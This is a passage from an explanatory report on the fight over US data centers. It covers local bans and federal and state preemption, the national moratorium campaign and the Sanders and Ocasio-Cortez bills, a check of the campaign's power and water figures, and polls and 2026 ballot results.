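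Opponents could sue over an inadequate environmental review, but Congress has just passed a bill that would make such lawsuits much less useful. The House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a broad permitting bill, on December 1, after the Senate approved it in November, and Trump has said he will sign it. According to *Congress Passes Sweeping Bill to Speed Up Pipelines, Power Lines and Mines* (Plumer and Diaz, 2026), judges could no longer halt a project because of a poor review. They could only order the agency to improve the review while construction continues. If that rule applies to the Navy's review, San Diego could win its case and get a better review without stopping construction of the data center.

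The city's best hope may therefore be Congress. Four of the area's representatives promised a bill to stop the data center (Horton, 2026, *San Diego congressional Democrats vow legislation to block NAVWAR data center*). Representative Sara Jacobs says that under her bill nobody could build a data center there without local consent (Elmer, 2026, *Congress could give San Diego more say over proposed data center*). Congress could do this because its power over federal land includes the power to let a city decide.

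### Gas pipelines and power lines

Bracewell notes that lawyers who think the federal government could override local bans on data centers on private land cite earlier disputes over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines. In both cases Congress had to pass a statute first, and the pipeline statute has worked far better than the one for power lines.

The Natural Gas Act of 1938 gave a federal commission authority over interstate gas. Congress extended the requirement for a federal certificate to new interstate pipelines generally in 1942, and in 1947 it let certificate holders take land by eminent domain. FERC, which inherited these powers, now approves a pipeline's route, and a county can't block it through zoning. But the act preserves the states' authority under the Clean Water Act, and in 2016 New York used that authority to block the Constitution Pipeline after FERC had approved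 it. A data center law modeled on the Natural Gas Act might override a county moratorium but still let New York refuse a water permit.

States have kept most of the authority over power lines. Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* (2026) describes a federal power that FERC has never used. In 2005 Congress let FERC approve lines inside corridors that the Energy Department had designated, if a state had "withheld approval for more than one year". Then two court rulings intervened:

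- In 2009 a federal appeals court held that a state which rejects a line has not "withheld approval". FERC could act when a state did nothing but not when it refused.
- In 2011 another appeals court threw out the department's first two corridors because it had not consulted the states adequately.

Congress tried to fix these problems in 2021, but by late April 2026 the department still had not designated a corridor, so FERC's power was not in effect. The 2009 ruling suggests that if a data center law let a federal agency step in only after a year of local delay, a county might escape the law by replacing its moratorium with a permanent ban.

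BAAJA would probably make federal authority over power lines much stronger. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting* that the bill, as introduced, would let FERC permit a line whenever doing so is in the public interest and would abolish the corridors. St. John (2026) reports in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that even environmental groups that fought the bill consider its transmission reforms vital. New lines could shorten the wait for power at many data centers, but a developer would still need the county's zoning approval.

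These precedents are stronger support for Congress's power to override local bans than for using that power. A pipeline from Pennsylvania to Massachusetts has to cross the states in between, so one refusal can deprive many other places of gas. A data center occupies one site, and a developer who loses it can look for another. The 300 MW project on farmland, for example, doesn't need that particular farm.

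The gas industry also accepted substantial regulation in return. A pipeline company must show that the public needs its project, and FERC regulates its rates. If Congress treated data centers the same way, a developer might have to prove to a federal agency that the country needs its 300 MW data center, which no zoning board requires now.

### What Washington has proposed

Congress came closest to overriding local data center rules in May 2025, perhaps without most members realizing it. The House passed a budget bill that would have halted enforcement of state and local AI regulations for ten years. According to the Center for American Progress Action, a left-leaning advocacy group, the halt would have covered laws that restrict or tax AI data centers. The bill's definition of an AI system included hardware, which supports that reading. A county could have argued that it was regulating a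 building's noise and water use, not an AI system. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The administration has since excluded siting from its campaign against state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and directed White House staff to draft a bill preempting them. But the bill was not to preempt lawful state rules on data center infrastructure, except through generally applicable permitting reforms. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework also left zoning, including the placement of AI infrastructure, to states and localities. Under the exception for permitting reforms, a federal law that sped up all large construction might still override some local rules on data centers.

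There appears to be no bill pending in December 2026 that would cancel local zoning for data centers. The closest ones deal with federal rules:

- The Protect American AI Act (H.R. 8037), from Representative Michael Baumgartner, would protect data center permits from lawsuits over environmental reviews. A House committee delayed its vote in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026).
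- Senator Tom Cotton's bill would reduce federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power.

BAAJA went much further than either, and its critics made data centers central to their campaign against it. The environmental law group Earthjustice warned that it would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout". Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the bill would help data centers, but only in some ways. It would do so largely by speeding up federal reviews and making energy projects easier to approve. A county's refusal to rezone farmland is not a federal action, so the bill's limits on federal environmental reviews would not affect it.

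An override looks even less likely in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. *Daily on Energy* reported that Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was still firmly opposed to a pause on data centers in November (Patteson and Merino, 2026). But he could oppose a national pause and still let counties adopt their own, and he is about to lose the chairmanship.

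### States and their own cities

A state can override local bans more easily than Congress can because cities and counties get their powers from the state. The rule against commandeering restricts only the federal government, so a town cannot use it against its own state legislature. Some state constitutions give cities "home rule", which lets them pass ordinances without specific permission for each one, but in most states the legislature can still override them on many subjects.

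San Marcos, Texas, is testing how far home rule goes. On June 16, 2026, its council voted 4 to 3 to define data centers in its zoning code and ban them citywide. Ma (2026), in *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers*, reports that no project was pending inside the city limits. In February, the council had refused to annex land for a 200-acre development that residents feared would use more than 25 million gallons of water a year. At least two other data centers are planned just outside the city, where the ban does not apply. Hays County, which has no power to ban data centers, passed a resolution with no legal force.

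State Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican, told Ma that he would challenge the ban under two state laws. One of them, House Bill 2559 of 2025, limits certain development moratoriums to 180 days. Bettencourt calls the ban a "de facto" moratorium, but the land experts Ma interviewed think the law does not apply because the city changed its zoning and did not pause applications. They seem to be right, since a moratorium delays a decision and San Marcos has already decided.

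The other is a 2023 law that its opponents nicknamed the "Death Star". It is a broad kind of field preemption that bars cities from regulating subjects certain state codes already cover, unless another statute expressly authorizes it. Texas expressly authorizes cities to zone, which gives San Marcos a good defense. But it is unclear which local rules the law forbids, and Robert Paterson, a land use specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ma that the law has had "a chilling effect" on cities. Paterson thinks courts could uphold the ban if it fits the city's comprehensive plan.

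The legislature is probably a bigger threat to San Marcos than the courts. In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas, inside their city. About six months later, a state law took away cities' power to adopt such bans. Legislators could do the same for data centers when they meet in 2027. They may be less eager to do so, because most Texans oppose data centers in their own communities and Governor Greg Abbott has called for tighter rules on them.

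Two smaller Texas cities chose rules that would be harder to challenge. Lockhart limited data centers to heavy industrial land, which it has in only two areas. Kerrville restricted where they can be built and requires developers to disclose their cooling systems and water use. A Lockhart council member told Ma that cities like hers lacked the money to defend an outright ban. But Ma reports that nearly half of the 248 data centers planned in Texas would be in unincorporated areas, where city zoning doesn't apply.

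North Carolina's two main bills, HB 1063 and SB 730, take the opposite approach to Bettencourt's and include clauses that preserve local zoning authority. Without such a clause, a developer with a certificate from the state utilities commission under HB 1063 could argue that the county no longer had a say. North Carolina law already forbids a city ordinance on a subject that the state clearly meant to regulate entirely by itself, and a detailed state program for data centers might seem to show that intent.

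These clauses preserve only the authority local governments already have. A county that removed data centers from the uses allowed on industrial land could still lose a challenge from an owner who invoked the state's down-zoning rule. Under SB 730, a county could refuse the 300 MW project but could not offer a tax rebate to attract it.

### Should a higher government override local bans?

The argument for overriding local bans is that a data center's benefits spread across the country while its neighbors bear much of the harm. Suppose the 300 MW project is worth $50 million a year to its owner and customers before local taxes, causes $10 million a year of harm to the town, and would pay the town $6 million a year in tax. The country would gain $40 million a year, but the town would lose $4 million, so it refuses. If every town refuses for the same reason, nobody builds the data center and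 the country loses the $40 million gain.

Such an override would leave the town $4 million a year worse off. The developer could instead offer another $5 million a year, which would leave the town better off and still be cheap for the developer. Supporters of an override therefore have to explain why such deals fail. Deals sometimes fail because the money goes to the town budget rather than to the 20 households that hear the noise, or because residents don't believe the developer's promises. But an override would make good deals rarer, since a developer with a legal right to build has little reason to pay anyone.

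The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Arizona, argues that data centers are basic infrastructure, "no different in principle" from transportation networks or energy production. It adds that restrictive zoning does not eliminate demand for them, as quoted in Intellectual Conservative's *Goldwater Institute Warns that Local Overregulation is Stopping Growth of Data Centers*. The second point also helps defenders of local restrictions, since the country loses little if a developer meets that demand elsewhere.

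Reason, a libertarian magazine that usually favors fewer limits on construction, doubts that preemption will help data centers. In *Federalism Will Save the Data Centers*, published in September, Christian Britschgi argues that state legislators have overridden local limits on new homes because they tend to favor growth more than town councils do, but that states have joined the crackdown on data centers. Some conservatives also object to preemption on principle. The Blaze Media column *Big Tech colonization is real* calls zoning laws "the last line of defense" for small towns.

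Britschgi has more confidence in competition among places. A town that wants the tax revenue can accept what its neighbor rejects, as Jay, Maine, tried to do. This requires only enough willing places with power and water, not a majority. The prediction looks reasonable for now, but it has become less certain because in 2026 even Texas halted new grid connections for data centers, and Arizona froze its main tax break for them. Competition also works badly when a willing town's neighbors share its aquifer or power grid but have no vote on its decision.

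Congress could limit local control over data centers without overriding it completely. Under the Telecommunications Act, a town still controls where cell towers go, but it must decide within a reasonable time, give written reasons based on substantial evidence, and not shut out wireless service altogether. Legal scholars such as Ostrow (2020) call this "process preemption". A similar law for data centers would make an open-ended moratorium very hard to defend, but a town could still reject a 300 MW project if it held a hearing and found that its wells could not supply the project.

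## The campaign for a national moratorium

Congress could also use its power over interstate commerce to stop data center construction nationwide. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group based in Washington, D.C., has campaigned for this since October 23, 2025. Its *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025) called for a halt to the approval and construction of "large-scale" data centers and described the group as "likely the first national organization" to do so. The group's executive director, Wenonah Hauter, called a halt "the only prudent action" while the country examined the possible harms.

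### What the letters demand

More than 230 groups signed the first letter to Congress, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), on December 8. More than 520 signed a second letter (Food & Water Watch, 2026) on June 11. Both call for "a national moratorium on the approval and construction of new data centers" and set no minimum size. Read literally, that would stop a hospital from building a small server facility. The June press release, Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), instead refers to "hyperscale" data centers, which is probably closer to what the organizers want.

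The halt would last "until adequate regulations can be enacted". The signers do not specify which regulations would be adequate and propose no end date. Some organizers leave open whether the halt should become a permanent ban. Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organizing director, said in June that people should consider "not how, but if this industry can operate in a responsible, sustainable manner".

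Most of the text stayed the same between December and June. The signers added the effects on tribal nations and replaced the December figure for electricity prices, a 21.3% increase from 2021 to 2024, with a 31% increase in residential prices from 2020 to 2025. Both times they blamed the increase largely on data centers, a stronger claim than the mixed regional evidence on electricity bills supports.

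### Checking the power and water figures

Both letters warn that if data centers tripled in five years, they would use as much electricity as about 30 million households. The figure goes back to a March 2025 fact sheet, Food & Water Watch's *A No Brainer* (2025), which states that data centers' demand could grow "up to threefold" from 2023 to 2028. That growth rate comes from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. According to Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*, the laboratory estimated 176 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours) for 2023 and projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. At 10.6 megawatt-hours per household:

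- Tripled use: 176 TWh × 3 = 528 TWh, or about 50 million households
- The letters' figure: 30 million households = about 318 TWh

The letters therefore combine a growth rate near the top of the range with a household figure that is too low for that rate. This is probably because the fact sheet's estimate of about 300 TWh, or 28 million households, covers only AI, while the letters apply a similar number to all data centers.

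More recent projections are higher than the campaign's figure. In June 2026, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected 464 TWh for 2028 and 649 TWh for 2030, enough for about 61 million households. All of these figures are estimates or projections, including the laboratory's figure for 2024, which is based on equipment shipments and models of how much power each device uses. Its projections assume that current trends continue and that no new regulations or power shortages slow construction.

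The water figure is much less reliable. According to the letters, tripling the number of data centers would take as much water as 18.5 million households use, "simply for cooling the computer servers". In an earlier version of the campaign's claim, Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) projected that AI could need "as much as" 720 billion gallons a year by 2028, enough for the indoor needs of 18.5 million households. The letters leave out the qualifiers "as much as" and "indoor".

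The Berkeley laboratory estimated that data centers directly used 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to Latitude Media. Tripling that gives 51 billion gallons, about one-fourteenth of the campaign's figure of 720 billion. Generating the data centers' electricity took about 12 times as much water as they used directly, and including it brings the tripled total to 663 billion gallons, fairly close to the campaign's figure. That figure is therefore plausible as a projection of total water use, including power plants, but not as the amount needed to cool servers.

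The campaign could make a better argument from peak demand. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, estimates that the centers could need 697 million to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity through 2030 if they keep using water as intensively as in 2024. New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. Data centers would not draw that much every day, but a town needs enough pipes and pumps for the hottest days of the year. Even at the upper estimate every day, they would use about 530 billion gallons a year.

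### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bills

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on March 25. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House bill on June 24 that WilmerHale describes as identical. Under the Senate text, buildings and equipment on one site or connected sites, under common control, count as an AI data center if they meet either of two tests:

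- companies use them to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever their power demand; or
- they have more than 20 MW of capacity and either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use liquid to cool individual components.

Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the bill as covering any data center above 20 MW. But an air-cooled 30 MW site with low-power racks would be exempt if nobody used it for AI at scale, a term the bill does not define. Unlike New York's order, the bill has no exemption for universities or hospitals. It also has none for the military.

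The bill would also stop more work than most state and local pauses do. Construction or upgrading "may not commence or proceed", so the developer of the 300 MW project on farmland would have to stop even if the building were half finished. The bill offers no compensation, and developers in that position would probably sue for it. The bill sets no fines, but the Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

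To end the halt, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that ensure the following:

1. The federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them.
2. Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
3. New and upgraded data centers do not raise utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
4. Affected communities can approve or reject these data centers.
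5. The data centers receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

One of the laws would also have to end the halt explicitly. Some of these conditions may be impossible to meet if taken literally, since any large building does some harm to the environment. A later Congress could repeal the halt without meeting any of them, because one Congress cannot bind the next. Passing any such law would be harder. As few as 41 senators could block it with a filibuster, and in September the Senate fell short of 60 votes even for a bill that only asked state regulators to consider a new standard. The halt is intended to be temporary, but it could easily last for years.

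Sanders introduced the Senate bill alone, while nine House Democrats cosponsored Ocasio-Cortez's version at its introduction (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee. The House bill went to Energy and Commerce and to Foreign Affairs (LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026)). The Foreign Affairs referral was probably made because the bill would also restrict chip exports. In March, the Associated Press judged that the legislation was unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026)). Both bills expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

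### Two different reasons for a halt

The signers of the letters mainly want to protect the environment and people's electricity bills. They mention AI's effects on society, but job loss is the only specific harm from AI products on their December list. Sanders' main concern is AI itself. Of the 16 findings in his bill, 15 cover the dangers of AI, its effects on jobs, or calls to regulate or pause it. The other describes the size and electricity use of a data center that Meta is building in Louisiana. Sanders' office wrote in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

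Ocasio-Cortez combines the two, citing government surveillance and sexually explicit deepfakes along with higher electricity bills. Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, is closer to the environmental groups. Food & Water Watch's *Representative Pallone*, a petition thanking him, quotes his call for a halt until data centers "don't harm our nation's air, water, and power bills".

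| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of December and June | Approval and construction of new data centers | "Adequate regulations" |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bills | Construction and upgrades of AI data centers | Laws on AI products, workers and data centers, with a clause ending the halt |
| Pallone's call in June | AI data centers | Protection for air, water and power bills |

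If Congress passed strict rules on power, water and pollution, Pallone would have what he asked for, and many of the letters' signers might be satisfied too. But the construction halt in the bills would continue, because Congress would not yet have created a system for approving AI products. Food & Water Watch supports the bills anyway. Its online form, *Congress*, lets supporters send their representatives a message backing the bills. The message covers water, energy bills and the climate but doesn't mention approval of AI products. Some people who send it may not realize how much Congress would have to do before construction could resume.

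### Does a local problem need a national halt?

The AI Now Institute makes a case for national action in its data center policy toolkit. It calls local control a "collective action problem", meaning that each community acting alone gets a worse result than all of them would get by acting together. The argument has four steps:

1. A data center can harm people outside the community that approves it.
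2. When a community refuses a project, the developer can move it somewhere with weaker protections.
3. Only the federal government can close off every such place.
4. It should therefore halt construction nationwide.

The claim that data centers' harms cross local boundaries is well supported, at least for electricity costs and air pollution, but noise and traffic are much more local.

The institute's example of relocation is the project that Elon Musk's xAI moved from Memphis to Mississippi. xAI could move because it found another suitable site nearby. A developer who needs a large grid connection soon may have few alternatives, so some refusals probably delay or stop a project without moving it. The institute does not estimate how often projects move.

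Even if many projects move, the argument shows only that Congress should set the same rules everywhere. A national minimum standard would also leave developers nowhere to escape to. Members of both parties have proposed targeted federal rules:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill in February that would require data centers to have their own power source.
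- Representative Robert Bresnahan, a Republican, would make federal tax credits for data centers depend on agreements to benefit the host community, according to WilmerHale.

Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told Newsweek that a nationwide moratorium would be "a blunt and economically costly response" (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium*, 2026). He would rather make developers pay the added cost of the power supply they need.

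Campaigners reply that rules take time to write and the country will have to live with whatever companies build in the meantime. Paco Fabián of Our Revolution, a progressive political group, warned in June that new projects could "lock us into decades of higher costs". Matt Shorraw of Physicians for Social Responsibility Pennsylvania said the combined effects on power, water and air "remain poorly understood". These are good reasons to pause gas plants and pipelines, which can operate for decades. The case for pausing construction until new electricity rates are set is weaker, because regulators can apply those rates to data centers that are already running.

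A national halt would also override communities that want a data center, such as Jay, Maine. The Sanders bill would give communities a say over data centers only after the halt ends.

The AI Now Institute's own proposal avoids some of these problems. It would halt construction for a limited time while states and towns wrote rules, and it would include a clause to keep any federal rules from overriding stricter state and local ones. The institute lists the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez legislation as a "strong example", although the Senate text has neither a time limit nor such a clause. Without the clause, federal standards adopted to end the halt might give companies a basis they mostly lack now for challenging local rules.

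### Would a halt buy time to regulate AI?

Sanders' argument does not depend on where data centers go within the United States. It has these steps:

1. AI could cause serious harm that current laws do not prevent.
2. Developers need new data centers to keep expanding AI.
3. Stopping construction in the US would slow AI worldwide, because the work would not simply move abroad.
4. Congress would use the extra time to pass good laws.

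The bill relies on statements by executives and scientists as evidence of AI's dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, for example, put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10% to 20%. These are personal judgments, and executives may have commercial reasons to make their products sound powerful. But several of those quoted have a financial interest in avoiding a pause, so it is hard to dismiss their warnings as coming only from opponents of AI.

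Existing data centers would keep running during a halt, and companies could use them to train new models. How much this weakens the argument depends on what counts as "upgrading" a data center, which Sanders' bill also forbids but does not define. The Berkeley laboratory assumes that AI chips last about five years. If operators could replace old chips with faster ones, they could do more AI work in the same buildings. If the ban covered replacements, the country's AI computing power would start to shrink as chips wore out. The bill would then be much more effective at slowing AI, but it would also do much more harm, since hospitals and businesses that rely on this computing power could lose service.

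According to AlgeriaTech's *The Federal Moratorium Proposal*, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that Sanders's bill would push investment overseas and help China and other competitors without reducing global emissions. Sanders anticipated this objection, and his bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI use to countries without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover AI products, workers and data centers, so probably no country would be exempt at first.

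The export ban could seriously slow construction in countries that depend on American technology. It would affect China less, because China already faces US restrictions on advanced chips and makes some of its own. The ban might also encourage other countries to buy Chinese chips. The Commerce Department would have to apply it to foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, as it already does in some of its controls on China.

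The executives quoted in the bill include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said he favored trying to slow down if other countries did. The bill does not meet these conditions, because the US would stop first and use its exports to pressure other countries to follow. This might work on allies, but neither man endorsed that approach in the statements the bill cites.

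Congress also seems unlikely to make good use of the time. Supporters can argue that a halt would give the country's richest companies a reason to accept regulation, since they could not build until a law passed, but the companies could lobby for repeal instead, which would let them build sooner and cost them less. A law regulating AI products directly would need the same majorities and would not require thousands of construction workers to stop work first. The best argument for starting with a halt is that Congress might agree more easily on stopping construction than on a detailed system for approving AI.

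### How the national group works with local campaigns

Food & Water Watch launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition on the day of the June letter. According to *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (Food & Water Watch, 2026), the coalition shares resources with local groups, helps them organize and lobbies for the federal bills. Eight organizations sit on its coordinating committee, including GreenLatinos, the climate group Third Act and the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network.

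The signatures show that the campaign has gained many local allies. Two Indiana groups signed in December and 19 signed in June, including No Data Centers Hobart Indiana and Protect Henry County. The number in North Carolina rose from 8 to 25. The number of signers is a poor measure of how many people support the demand, though, because Greenpeace USA and a firewood business in North Dakota each count as one.

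The local groups do different work in different states:

- **Indiana.** Citizens Action Coalition has worked with communities to stop at least a dozen proposals, by the national coalition's count. It also organized 27 groups to call for a statewide moratorium.
- **North Carolina.** The coalition credits the Environmental Justice Network and its partners with helping to pass at least 17 local moratoriums.
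- **Pennsylvania.** Physicians for Social Responsibility and Food & Water Watch have fought individual projects and pushed for a three-year pause on state permits.
- **New York.** Food & Water Watch members have joined Rockland County residents at a protest outside Orangetown's town hall, shown in a photograph with Mural's *Harvard scholar* (2026). The coalition also promised to press Governor Hochul to sign the legislature's moratorium bill.

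The coalition has an interest in claiming credit for these results, and local boards often had other reasons to act. Besides working toward a federal bill, the AI Now Institute and several groups in the campaign offer a workshop to help organizers in places that have already adopted a moratorium use the pause to win lasting rules.

Opponents claim the campaign only pretends to be local. Power the Future, a group that supports the fossil fuel industry, says the campaign is now run by environmental groups that spent more than $150 million electing Democrats in 2024. Food & Water Watch replies that people with higher bills or a data center next door do not need anyone to tell them about the effects. Both could be right, since a national group can have partisan aims and still help residents with their own complaints. The groups' election spending has no bearing on whether a national halt is a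 good idea.

### Divisions among environmentalists and unions

Not all environmental groups support a national halt. Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth signed both letters, but the Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Environmental Defense Fund and Earthjustice signed neither. Their absence shows that Food & Water Watch has not united the movement's largest organizations behind the demand, though it doesn't prove that they oppose it. The Environmental Defense Fund's comments on New York's pause stressed clear rules, a more limited goal than the one in the coalition's slogan, "No New Data Centers!"

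Progressive Democrats disagree as well. Representative Ro Khanna of California has proposed a "data center bill of rights", which would set conditions on data centers without halting them. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) treats Khanna's resolution and Ocasio-Cortez's bill as rival approaches from possible presidential candidates. Khanna's approach would be easier to reconcile with union support for construction, but it would give companies less reason to negotiate, since they could keep building in the meantime.

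The campaign is weakest among labor unions. Food & Water Watch says the coalition includes labor groups, but only one union appears to have signed the June letter, Local 704 of the American Federation of Government Employees, which represents Environmental Protection Agency staff in the Midwest. No construction union signed. Pipefitters' leaders had already opposed New York's pause, and under a national halt their members could not turn to projects in other states.

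Supporters of the federal bills reply that AI could eliminate more jobs than data centers create. In *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (Office of André Carson, 2026), Carson, an Indiana Democrat and cosponsor, acknowledged that data centers could both create and eliminate jobs. The bills would also require union jobs at data centers built after the halt, but that would do little for a pipefitter who loses work now, because nobody knows when construction would resume. Most of the people who would lose construction work are not the office workers whose jobs the campaign expects AI to replace.

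### After the midterm elections

Support in Congress for a moratorium grew in 2026, but from a very low level. On July 1, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a moratorium was "not on the table" in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, a week after Pallone had called for one. By the end of the month, Pallone wanted either safeguards or a halt, and was threatening a nationwide moratorium if Democrats won the House, according to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026).

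Democrats then won both chambers in November. At a Food & Water Watch press conference at the Capitol on November 17, Representatives Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine joined two newly elected Democrats, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, in urging Congress to pass the moratorium bill (Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026)). McGovern's support could be particularly useful because he is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides how most major bills reach the House floor. *Tell the Incoming Congress*, a petition from the media policy group Free Press Action, also asks the new Congress to adopt a moratorium.

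Hawley, a prominent Republican, also called for a moratorium the week before the press conference and urged his party to act before it lost the Senate majority. Some other senators support narrower pauses, which do not commit them to a national one. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called for a statewide one in August.

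A national halt is still very unlikely before January 2029. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have to reintroduce their bills, win 60 votes in the Senate, and get President Trump's signature or override his veto with two-thirds of both chambers. Pallone's threat could have an effect well before then. He will probably be the next chair of the committee that handles most energy legislation, and he could hold hearings and offer companies a choice of accepting binding rules on power and water or facing a continuing campaign to stop them from building at all.

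## What the opposition has changed: polls, votes and construction

With a national halt unlikely, opponents of data centers have to win in towns, counties and states. By late 2026 most of the public agreed with them and they had won almost every local vote on the subject, yet companies were starting more construction than ever. Polls and counts of moratoriums don't measure how much construction the opposition has stopped, because residents who dislike data centers may never get to vote on one, and a town's ban may not stop any projects.

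### What the polls measured

Seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of an AI data center in their own community, according to a widely repeated Gallup finding. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which reports the figure, dates the survey to May, while *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) dates it to March. Gallup probably interviewed people in March and published the results in May.

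Slade and colleagues, writing for the campaigning outlet More Perfect Union, describe the result as 70% of Americans disapproving of data centers. That claim is too broad, because the question was about respondents' own communities. Someone may want the country to have more data centers and still not want one nearby, as many people feel about airports. The result indicates what residents will probably think of a proposal before their county board, but not whether voters want Congress to pass a national moratorium.

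A second pollster, Embold Research, got almost the same result. Its survey, cited in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026), found that 71% of Americans opposed data center construction in their area, up from 42% in the summer of 2025. The rise may matter more than the level. If Embold asked the same question both times, opponents went from a minority to a large majority in about a year, which helps explain why politicians who had courted data centers in 2025 were restricting them in 2026.

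The sources differ on why people object. Korolov names energy costs as the main reason, but Slade and colleagues report that 72% of Gallup's respondents cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns. A company that pays for all its own power under the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge may satisfy a resident who fears a higher bill, but not one who fears noise or a dry well.

### Local votes on data centers

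A ballot measure is a better test of opposition than a poll because voters decide on a specific text and the result usually has legal force. In June 2026, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers, according to McGuireWoods. Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* reports that a developer had withdrawn its plan for a 49.9 MW data center there before the vote, so the ban itself did not stop a project.

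Voters favored limits in all six local measures decided before November 3, and in 40 of the 41 decided that day, as Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, reports for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. The 41 measures had very different effects:

| What voters did on November 3 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full or partial ban | 17 |
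| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved new zoning, a voter-approval rule or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refused a rezoning, a new permitted use or a village's negotiating terms | 6 |
| Took the opponents' side in a nonbinding vote | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement | 1 |

About half of the measures banned or paused data centers. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) overstates the result by saying that voters in every place but one either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The nine nonbinding votes changed no law, and a voter-approval rule lets a project go ahead if voters approve it in a later election.

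The measures most likely to affect real projects were those on specific sites, not the bans. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, turned down four requests to rezone residential land for industry, so developers can't build data centers on those sites. In Janesville, Wisconsin, any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site now needs voters' approval. Viridian Partners has proposed an $8 billion, 800 MW data center there.

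Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where the measure would have required a review of certain developments, including data centers. It was much milder than the bans that passed elsewhere, so the town's voters evidently did not share the widespread opposition to data centers. Three more measures were due for a vote in December: two in Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds for data centers, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, to prohibit them.

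Slade and colleagues report that 77% of votes on the November measures went against data centers. They count 265,967 votes on 47 measures, six more measures than Ballotpedia lists, and call them all moratoriums, although most were not. The percentage is close to the national polls, but the voters were not a national sample. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures Ballotpedia lists, and Mahoney reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which go on the ballot only where opponents have organized. The vote total was also only about a quarter of one percent of the turnout in each of the previous two midterms, which exceeded 110 million.

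### Candidates in November

Campaigns spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television ads that featured data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Their platforms included "hard-line stances" against data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat the state's Republican senator after running ads against "Data Center Darline".

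Texas had the most at stake. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers. The research group Good Jobs First projects that the exemption will cost the state close to $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

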